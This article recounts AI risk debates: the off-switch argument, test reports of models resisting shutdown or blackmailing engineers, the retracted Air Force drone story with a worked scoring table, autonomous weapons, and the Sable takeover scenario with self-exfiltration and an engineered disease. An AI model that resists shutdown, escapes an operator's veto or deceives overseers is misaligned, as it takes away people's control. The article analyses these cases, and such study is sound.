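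Suppose the coffee is worth one point and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off before it gets there. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it presses the button.

LeCun answered that he understood the argument perfectly well, but that it applied only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them such objectives without safeguards. He had several more specific replies:

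- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
- Designers would put safeguards into the objective, and a way to add more when something went wrong.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses, which have no intelligence at all.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

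A penalty for pressing the button does work as a safeguard in the example. If the robot loses 0.02 points by pressing it, it can expect only 0.98, so it leaves the person alone. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 50 per cent, the robot can expect only 0.5 points by leaving the person alone, and the same penalty is far too small to deter it. A designer who knew about the button could make the penalty enormous. But Russell worried about everything the designer hadn't thought of, and he saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it.

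Zador objected that killing people would be a strange way for a robot to make sure it could fetch coffee. He argued that a robot that wasn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, and one that was could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to prevent. Zador's objection is a good one against stories in which the machine always chooses murder, but it doesn't address people losing control of the machine.

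LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, as an example of how easily people correct a bad objective. Russell said the example supported his own argument, because a company full of experts had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and had found out afterwards. LeCun thought this was unremarkable, since people have always fixed laws and incentives when bad side effects appeared.

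Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether the next mistake would also leave time for a correction. LeCun saw little risk that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell might not. Bengio agreed with LeCun that what they were discussing was very different from the Terminator scenarios in the media, but thought it wasn't too early to start work on the problem.

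LeCun also argued that subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives. Otherwise, he said, orangutans would try to dominate one another for instrumental reasons. Turner, who was then working on the proof about optimal policies, later replied that orangutans show only that some fairly intelligent minds don't seek power. Whether the machines people build will resemble them is a separate question. Turner also thought the whole debate was confused, because the participants argued about whether a machine would seek power instead of asking how probable that was under stated assumptions.

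LeCun has since emphasized design. Futurism quotes him as saying that evolution hardwired people with drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants will also have hardwired drives, which their makers can choose. This is a better argument than the earlier one about evolution, but it is a prediction about engineering that could turn out wrong in the ways Russell described.

The premise about evolution may not be permanent either. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the selfish machine*, quotes the premise to question it. Developers already keep some models and discard others. For now they select for usefulness, which should favour systems that are easy to direct, much as farmers bred docile cattle. Selection would be more worrying if AI systems could copy themselves without permission, because those hardest to delete would then become the most common.

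### Scary stories in 2026

Writers still raise the survival-instinct objection. Boudry (2026) makes it in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, using HAL and Skynet as examples. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* applies it to experiments that are themselves now told as horror stories.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it hired a human through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The essay checks this account against the transcripts and finds that the model came up with the lie but not the plan. The researchers had told it to hire somebody, said it already had an account, and given it a false name and a credit card. When it went off track, they reminded it that the worker could solve such puzzles.

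Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay cites transcripts from the testing organization Apollo Research, in which researchers told the model to promote renewable energy at all costs, adding that "Nothing else matters". They then showed it an email explaining that the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy and so was replacing the model. The email also described how the model might copy itself.

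Quanta Magazine is right that Harari and Hinton left out facts their audiences needed. Both took staged tests literally, and the full accounts are much less frightening. But the essay goes too far in treating the renewable-energy test as a refutation of Hinton's argument. When asked about it, Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realize it has to survive to do what people asked. Russell's coffee robot illustrates the same argument, and it was also following a person's instructions. A model that tries to escape replacement because it was told to promote renewable energy is an example of this, though the researchers did a great deal to produce it.

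In the essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answers Hinton with her own coffee example. If you ask a person for a cup, they don't start accumulating the world's resources to make sure nothing stops them. This is true, and the usual explanation is that people care about many things besides your coffee. How much language models also care about other things depends on what they pick up from human writing and later training. The disagreement over the paperclip machine was about the same question.

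Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, has a more radical objection. He argues that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and would fall apart if it stopped maintaining them. A language model's existence doesn't depend on what it outputs. The essay concludes that self-preservation must be a system's main goal or not a goal at all. That may well be true of caring, but Russell's robot presses the button without caring about anything, and the Future of Life Institute would add that a heat-seeking missile can hit its target without wanting anything.

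More recent evidence fits neither story very well. VICE repeats reports that some models sabotaged shutdown scripts in tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, and that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. Palisade's phrase "survival drive" sounds like Skynet, but VICE explains it as a tendency to stay on to finish an assigned task. Much of the sabotage may have come from ambiguous instructions, but the models that took shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks had not been told to succeed at any cost. This behaviour is far from a will to live. But if a readiness to get round obstacles counts as a goal of the models' own, there is some evidence of such goals in today's systems, where the essay says there is "no evidence".

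Some sceptics concede that the difference between a real motive and an imitation may not matter much in practice. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models show only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares undying love shows only the appearance of romance, but grants that the appearance "can be worrying enough". Mitchell says that an AI with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

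## Slaughterbots: a film about small drones that was drawn into the superintelligence debate

In 2017, two years before he argued with LeCun about a robot that fetches coffee, Stuart Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes about small drones that kill people on human orders. Russell wrote a one-page outline, the production company Space Digital turned it into a script that kept little of the original, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film. It premiered in Geneva that November at a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. By late December it had more than two million views.

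In the film, the head of an invented arms company presents a new drone in the style of a phone launch. The drone fits in his palm, recognizes faces, and carries a small explosive charge, which it uses to blow open a mannequin's skull. He tells the audience that a $25 million order would buy enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. At the end, Russell appears as himself, says that the film combines technologies that already exist, and warns against letting machines choose to kill people. He wanted governments to ban such weapons by treaty.

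Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand. Yet many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real, he recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

### A weapon that obeys

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Russell compares it to a chess program, whose author presses the start button but doesn't choose the moves. He writes that there is "no evil intent, no self-awareness". In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell said that a slaughterbot would need to work only 90 per cent of the time, or even 50.

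The film's scenario therefore doesn't depend on any of the premises behind an AI takeover. Its drones are only intelligent enough to find a face, and they have no goals of their own. They do what their owners intend, and misalignment would, if anything, make them less effective as weapons.

Russell worries about how many drones one person could launch. *Robots in war* (World Economic Forum, 2016), which came out before the film, calls a system scalable if its users can increase its impact simply by having many more of it. One person could order a thousand autonomous drones to attack, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. Russell imagines a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and thinks a shipping container could hold a million. A large container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves each drone roughly the space of a four-centimetre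 cube, so the fit would be tight but the claim is not absurd. The charge would probably be big enough to kill. In 2018 a Swiss government centre set off three grams against a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

### Scharre's objections and the war in Ukraine

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomy in weapons. In December 2017 he attacked the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) gives the opening of his article, in which he says that the film works well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. What he disputed were four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

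- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

He called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Since then, the war in Ukraine has tested several of the points they disagreed on.

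On mass production, Russell and his co-authors answered that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. Governments now make small lethal drones in great numbers. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) repeats an estimate that they cause about 70 per cent of all casualties in Ukraine. In *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack*, Schneier (2025) puts the cost of the 117 drones that Ukraine sent against Russian bombers in June 2025 at about $300 each. At that price, the $25 million in the film would buy about 83,000 drones.

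But most military drones still have human pilots, and nobody has used them to wipe out half a city. DSHR's Blog (2024) concluded that the war had taken "giant steps" towards slaughterbots without yet producing any. Russell had told Crowder that anyone who wanted to use tens of thousands of drones would have to do without pilots. The war suggests this is true only if the drones all have to attack at once, because over months an army can use enormous numbers with a pilot for each flight. Scharre was too sceptical about production, but so far he has been right about how governments would use the drones they produced.

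His second objection was that every military technology has a countermeasure. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and he thought that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. The film shows larger drones blasting holes in walls to let the small ones in. He answered that defenders could use several layers.

Russell knew of no effective countermeasure in 2017. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected it would be useless against a big swarm. He accepted that defenders might send up their own drones, but they would need to have them ready almost everywhere an attack might happen.

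Russell has also argued that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough, because an attacker can send three. If the drones fail independently, at least one of the three will succeed 99.2 per cent of the time, but a defence that stops the first, such as chicken wire, will probably stop the others too.

In Ukraine neither side has kept an advantage for long. Some Russian drones trail an optical fibre, which makes them impossible to jam. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian device, apparently a prototype, that spins a long stretch of razor wire to cut the fibres on the ground. It concludes that every drone and every countermeasure can be beaten. Very small drones are also hard to detect, because radar sensitive enough to find them also picks up birds, according to Scientific American. Scharre was right that these weapons aren't unstoppable. But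 if defending against them were as easy as putting up chicken wire, they would not be causing most of the casualties in a war between two armies that expect them.

The two sides disagreed less about terrorists than their tone suggested. Scharre wrote that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell thought that a group with only a few dozen drones might as well pilot them by hand. They disagreed about large attacks. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) cited a recent attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and predicted larger attacks with more autonomous drones, but he did not expect them to cause mass destruction. In the part of this article that CNAS (2018) reprinted, he attributed the remaining disagreement as much to politics and how institutions react to new technology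 as to engineering.

That prediction has held up well. According to an estimate on DSHR's Blog, precision strikes have become ten to a hundred times cheaper, and even individuals can now afford them. Yet in November 2026 campaigners for a ban still claimed only that drones had struck targets independently in a few cases, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

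One of those instances came on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone aimed at propane tanks at a petrol station hit a wall before reaching them and killed three civilians. Citing the New York Times, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) says they could be the first civilians in this war whose deaths reporters have traced to a completely AI-driven weapon. *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (DroneXL, 2026) adds that the drone had chosen the target itself, using a commercial Nvidia computer module.

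An earlier UN report described Turkish Kargu drones autonomously hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The Ukrainian company Saker also claimed small autonomous attacks in 2023, though Scharre (2024) noted in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* that nobody had independently verified the claim.

The Zaporizhzhia drone confirms the film's depiction of autonomy but very little else in it. It was a single experimental weapon that was looking for tanks of gas rather than a face, and it missed. It does refute the objection that such weapons were decades away. Russia used it less than nine years after Russell spoke in Geneva in 2017, where the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

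### Whether a treaty would help

Scharre also argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons at home and might not cover the drones in the film. The laws of war forbid weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but these drones kill exactly the people their owners pick.

Russell and his co-authors called the claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive "inconsistent with the historical record". Their best example is chemical weapons. Russell told Crowder that anyone can find the recipes, but because of the treaty nobody mass-produces the weapons, and chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders. This is a good answer, because a treaty that prevented only mass production would still prevent the attack that worries him most. It doesn't answer the point about coverage, but a compromise Russell later discussed would. That compromise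 would ban autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload, much as an 1868 declaration banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Major powers could keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell thinks this would be better than nothing, but worries that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

No version has come into force. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted countries to start negotiating in 2026, and early in the Geneva conference that November a clear majority backed talks on a binding agreement by 2028. But the conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions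 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the outcome was two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty. In 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and anything these talks produce in 2028 will fall outside that period.

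### How the two subjects became one

Russell made the film partly to stop people associating autonomous weapons with *The Terminator*. A very senior US defence official had assured him, "with a straight face", that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had never suggested that they would, and he concluded that if this official had no idea what the campaign was about, probably nobody else did. The film helped somewhat. Russell says that pictures from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced those of the Terminator in news articles on autonomous weapons.

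The habit continues, though. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) has a stock picture with the file name "killer-robots-army", while *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026), which covered the November talks for NPR, has a photograph of a real Ukrainian drone.

But the two debates involved some of the same people. Russell is also one of the best-known academics warning that humans could lose control of AI. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on both subjects. Its president, Tegmark, answered Scharre in 2018 and criticized the Geneva result in 2026. When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed a letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* joked that the "noted AI doomsayer" Musk and others wanted a ban on "evil robots".

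Campaigners sometimes linked the two subjects deliberately. On its *AI Alignment Podcast*, the Future of Life Institute asked Scharre whether rules for these weapons mattered for long-term alignment, and whether AI was an existential risk. The institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021) covers whether governing these weapons could set norms for AI in general. A forum post, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, makes the connection in its title (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can). This is reasonable as an argument about diplomacy, since both problems involve rival countries that each fear falling behind, but if these weapons are a test, the Geneva talks are a discouraging early result.

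The phrase "killer robots" further blurred the distinction between autonomous weapons and AI takeover. Human Rights Watch and other groups adopted it for their campaign in 2013, but killer robots had been stock characters in science fiction since the play *R.U.R.* (1920). Russell calls the label misleading. When the host of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast brought up *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *2001*, Scharre explained that the discussion was not about robots that build other robots and launch them on their own. In 2023 the US Air Force colonel's tale of a drone that killed its operator combined the fear of autonomous weapons with the fear of AI turning against the people who control it.

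Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly avoided the subject of superintelligence, but they have used science fiction. Human Rights Watch worried early on about robots shooting children who were playing with toy guns, which is a question about the laws of war. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition, published *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* on a website that has sections on race, gender and "digital dehumanisation", but none with superintelligence in its title. The site also advertises an art contest named "Future 2045". The Future of Life Institute released a second *Slaughterbots* film in 2021, which shows more fictional attacks on civilians.

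Confusing the drones with superintelligence weakens the case against them, because it makes weapons that engineers can already build look like fantasy. It also lets officials truthfully deny that Skynet is coming without discussing what a thousand obedient drones could do. The summary of *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that US defence officials mislead themselves in a similar way, since talk of Terminators can hide duller military uses of AI, such as data analysis.

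The confusion hurts the argument about superintelligence by reinforcing the old mistake of locating the danger in metal bodies. Even a perfectly enforced ban on autonomous weapons would leave Russell's coffee robot with the same reason to avoid being switched off, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia are not evidence of whether an AI would turn against its makers. An article in Stuff for the fortieth anniversary of *The Terminator* points out that today's military drones don't hate us and aren't superintelligent.

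The one overlap between the two dangers is that autonomous weapons can be hacked. Russell lists hacking among the practical objections to these weapons, because an intruder could turn them against their owners. A human army is harder to take over, since soldiers can refuse orders. If a misaligned AI could break into the systems that control such weapons, it would not have to build its own or persuade anyone to fire them. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that ethicists who study military AI concentrate on physical weapons and give too little weight to the risk of losing control.

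## The Air Force drone that never killed its operator

The drones in *Slaughterbots* do what their owners want, but in May 2023 a US Air Force officer described a drone that turned on its operator. For about a day, news outlets around the world reported this as the result of a military test, though no such test had taken place. Listeners had often mistaken illustrations for forecasts, but this time the speaker himself presented an illustration as a real event.

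### Three paragraphs in a conference report

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had helped develop a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, and was working on F-16s that fly themselves. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on 23 and 24 May, he warned against relying too much on AI, saying it was easy to trick and found unexpected ways to reach its goals.

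His example was a drone trained in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator." Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

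Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, gave the talk three paragraphs under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", so the conference's hosts made the comparison with *The Terminator* before any newspaper had the story. They quote Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", which sounds like a description of a real test. Their next item is about another American officer, Matthew Brown, who was writing openly fictional stories about future operations to get decision-makers thinking about new technology. Hamilton's story would have needed no correction if he had also introduced it as fiction.

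### One day of news

The report appeared on 26 May and attracted little attention until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of it, according to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI took the*. Many of these posts did not mention a simulation. One tweet, shown in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), told the whole story in five short sentences without mentioning one, though the attached screenshot did. *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), on the website of the radio station 98.7 The River, credited its information to a Twitter user who had found it in the society's report.

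The news sites followed on 1 June. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) described "a virtual test staged by the US military" and attributed the claim to an official. TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, presented the imaginary death as real.

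The timing helped the story spread. DroneDJ (2023) noted that in the same week, leading figures in AI had compared its dangers to those of pandemics and nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that a year earlier the story might have interested only a few specialist communities.

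The correction came very quickly. Vice's log of changes shows three steps:

- **1 June, 8:37 p.m.:** Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that nobody had died.
- **2 June, 12:55 a.m.:** it added the Air Force's denial.
- **2 June, 7:30 a.m.:** it added Hamilton's retraction.

Reporters at Insider, which had also run the story, asked the Air Force about it. A spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation and said Hamilton's remarks seemed to have been "taken out of context". Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

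Hamilton's explanation is the better of the two, because "we were training it" doesn't describe a hypothesis in any context. Some people doubted both explanations. Gizmodo wrote of a "retraction tour", and Boing Boing's *USAF colonel changes his story about simulated AI drone murder* (2023) joked that the drones had got to him. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* questioned whether press officers at headquarters would know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Full Fact could not find out who had devised the thought experiment. But the only source for the test has withdrawn the claim, and nobody has produced other evidence that the test took place.

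### What the correction reached

Most of the larger outlets amended their stories. Insider and Vice did so in stages, as dot.LA recounts, first reporting that the Air Force had not run the simulation and then that there had been no simulation. Fox News changed its headline to *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed*, although the page's web address still has the old wording. Jalopnik published a separate correction, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023), who had quoted the society's report, added a note inside the quotation.

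Social media users kept spreading the original story. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, checked an Instagram video from 2 June about a drone that "had a mind of its own". Dunya News, in *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical*, found another user who posted "Literally, Skynet" after the retraction. By 4 June, Axbom (2023) had seen people cite the story in articles and talks, and blamed its shock value.

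By 2026 the story seems to have survived mainly on old pages. In January of that year a Greek news site still carried Protothema's *US Air Force AI drone ‘killed operator, attacked comms towers’ in simulation* (2023) with its original opening, which reported the simulation as real. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* also kept its headline. Hamilton was still talking publicly about flying alongside AI drones in January 2024, as Demarest (2024) reported in *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet*.

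### Why the drone would score more by killing its operator

An example with invented numbers shows the logic of the story. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator approves six attacks and forbids four because those sites are close to a hospital. If the drone obeys, it scores 60. If it kills the operator first, nobody can forbid the other four attacks, so it destroys all ten sites and scores 100. The designers gave no points for obedience, so the drone scores more by killing the operator even though nobody taught it to dislike them.

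The obvious remedy is to penalize the drone for killing the operator, but the penalty has to be large enough. If it is 30 points, the drone still scores 70 by killing the operator. A penalty of 50 is enough on this mission, but not on one with twenty sites and eight refusals, where the drone scores 120 by obeying and 150 by killing the operator. A reader commenting on Pires's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* wrote that extra kills would quickly make up for a few lost points.

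A penalty of 1,000 points protects the operator on any realistic mission, but it does nothing for the tower:

| What the drone does | 10 points per site destroyed | The same, minus 1,000 for killing the operator | 10 points per site destroyed with the operator's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | −900 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |
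| Tricks the operator into approving all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The designers could add a penalty for destroying the tower, but the drone could then fly behind a hill, where it couldn't receive the order to stop. Each penalty rules out one way of escaping the operator's veto, but the drone would still gain the same 40 points by finding another.

The rule in the last column is much better. The drone earns points only for attacks the operator has approved, so it needs the operator alive and the radio working. The remaining danger is that the drone could deceive the operator and score 100 by pointing its camera so that the hospital stays out of the picture.

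The story therefore works only if the drone can treat silence as permission. Yet in Hamilton's account a human gave the final "go" or "no-go", and The War Zone asked how a drone that needed approval for every strike could have attacked anyone without it. It also asked why the programmers had only deducted points for attacks on their own side instead of making such attacks impossible, for instance by marking off areas where the drone can't fire. Any sensible engineer would add that restriction to protect the operator and the tower, but it wouldn't stop the drone from flying behind the hill.

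### What people made of the retraction

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called the story a lie with a "business-model" in Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*. He argued that the horror story is also an advertisement, because a drone that can work out that its operator is in the way must be very clever. He used Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's boasts. In his view, AI companies would much rather hear that their products might end the world than that those products are too unreliable to fly drones or decide who gets bail.

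This argument explains Hamilton's motives poorly. He wasn't selling anything, had called AI "very brittle" the year before, and told the story to warn people against trusting AI. Doctorow himself found it odd that an officer would invent a story suggesting that his whole department should be shut down. The argument better explains the story's appeal, since a drone that outwits the Air Force is more exciting than one that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

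Doctorow accepted that such failures happen, even though the story had been retracted. He called the tale a standard example of reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. His own example was a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose programmer wanted fewer collisions. Its only collision sensor was on the front, so it learned to drive backwards and battered itself against the furniture.

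Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging technology, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed that people were considering dangers early. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said the department's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught any such problem.

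A real simulation with this result would have been alarming, but it would also have shown that the Air Force was looking for such failures and had found one before anybody got hurt. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, had much the same first reaction: "this is why we test". Hamilton's retraction is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because it removed the evidence that anyone had checked for this behavior as well as the evidence that a drone had shown it.

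Believers in AI risk could misuse the story too. BroBible's *AI Military Drone Attacks Its Human Operator Because He Was Interfering With* presented it as the paperclip maximizer "in real life". The paperclip argument had never depended on the drone story, but the retraction seemed to weaken the argument for anyone who had accepted that comparison.

### Whether the illustration was sound

The story works as an illustration of a badly written score. Anyone can check the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on whether a drone ever flew. The story has the same structure as Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, and it illustrates instrumental convergence without any talk of survival. In its second half, which has no counterpart in the coffee robot example, the trainers notice the failure, fix it, and get a new one.

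Hamilton claimed more than this, though, when he said that nobody needed an experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Anyone can see without an experiment that the score rewards killing the operator, but an experiment is a good way to find out whether a drone trained on that score would discover this.

The drone in his story "started realizing" that the operator was an obstacle. Scharre told DefenseScoop that systems trained by reward often do surprising things because they take instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring, but rarely because they have understood their situation and turned on their controllers. His favourite example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

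Such programs learn mostly from things they have tried. To learn that killing the operator raises its score, the drone would have needed a simulation with an operator it could hit and a radio link that failed when it did. It would then have had to attack the operator by chance and collect the extra points. People who build a simulator for hunting missile sites have little reason to include such an operator or link. Shanahan was therefore probably right, about the drones of 2023, that it "couldn't have happened" as described.

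That judgment is less reliable for later systems. An agent built on a current language model can reason from a description of its situation, so it could spot the loophole without first coming across it by chance. Whether it would use the loophole depends on what else it learned in training.

The condition about silence also matters outside the story. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base, under a programme that Hamilton had worked on. The agent controls the aircraft's flight with a "human-on-the-loop", which usually means that a person watches and can step in but doesn't approve each action. Under the same arrangement, a weapon would go ahead if its operator stayed silent, so its designers would have to decide what it should do when the radio went dead.

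## Book-length scenarios: Sable and AI 2027

Colonel Hamilton's drone story became false news because he told a made-up story as if it had happened. Two much longer takeover scenarios appeared in 2025, both with explanations of how to read them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a story about an AI called Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and said it was not a prediction. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, was presented as their best guess at what would happen, with dates. People who read *AI 2027* as a forecast are therefore reading it roughly as intended, unlike people who read the paperclip story that way.

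### Sable

The Sable story fills the second of the book's three parts. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it starts when a company called Galvanic finishes training a new reasoning model, Sable, and sets it to work on a large batch of mathematical problems. Much of Sable's reasoning is in strings of numbers instead of English, so nobody can read it. Sable ends up with goals that Galvanic never intended. It hides them, gets a copy of itself out of the company, makes money and finds people to work for it.

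Sable still needs those people, because it can't yet run power stations and factories on its own. Eventually it releases an engineered disease, which returns in several waves, and the survivors hand more and more work to AI and robots. Once the machines can keep an economy going without help, Sable no longer needs humans, and they die out.

In Yudkowsky's older story about diamondoid bacteria, an AI that can already outthink everybody kills them all in the same second. Sable starts out weaker and takes much longer. It also kills with a disease, which readers can accept as possible without consulting a chemist. Exotic machinery appears only after people have effectively lost.

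In *Resources for Part II*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction", because each step may look plausible, yet a handful of such steps makes the whole path very unlikely. But they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, since many paths lead to the same place. Where they could, they wrote several options into the plot to show that none of them helps. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the outcome, that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default, as the "one easy call" in a subject full of hard ones.

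So the disclaimer covers how the takeover happens but not how it ends. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very confident forecast with one condition. A virologist who found a mistake in the story's account of Sable's disease would not have refuted that forecast. But a reader who finds the story convincing has seen only a few ways a takeover could happen, all chosen by the authors, and still needs an argument that the others end the same way.

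### Parable, thriller or warning

The Wikipedia article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Anjana Ahuja, who put the book on a best-of-the-year list and called it "chillingly plausible". It also quotes Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, who found the claims credible and said the book sometimes resembled a thriller in which "the thrills come from the obliteration of literally everything of value". Both were judging the whole book, so their praise doesn't show that they believed the Sable scenario.

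Others thought the storytelling had replaced evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, treats the book as an extended metaphor. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, admired the prose but called the central thesis unproven. The reviewer wanted to know how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before anyone built the first superhuman system. The Sable story is set in that last period and depicts an AI succeeding, but this doesn't show how likely success is. *Book Review*, a long and sympathetic post, softened the book's title to "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies."

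Paul Topping, a reader commenting on Scott Aaronson's post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also complained that talk of AI takeover "lends a science-fiction aspect to the subject as a whole", so that some people take today's AI problems less seriously. Yudkowsky had expected to put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

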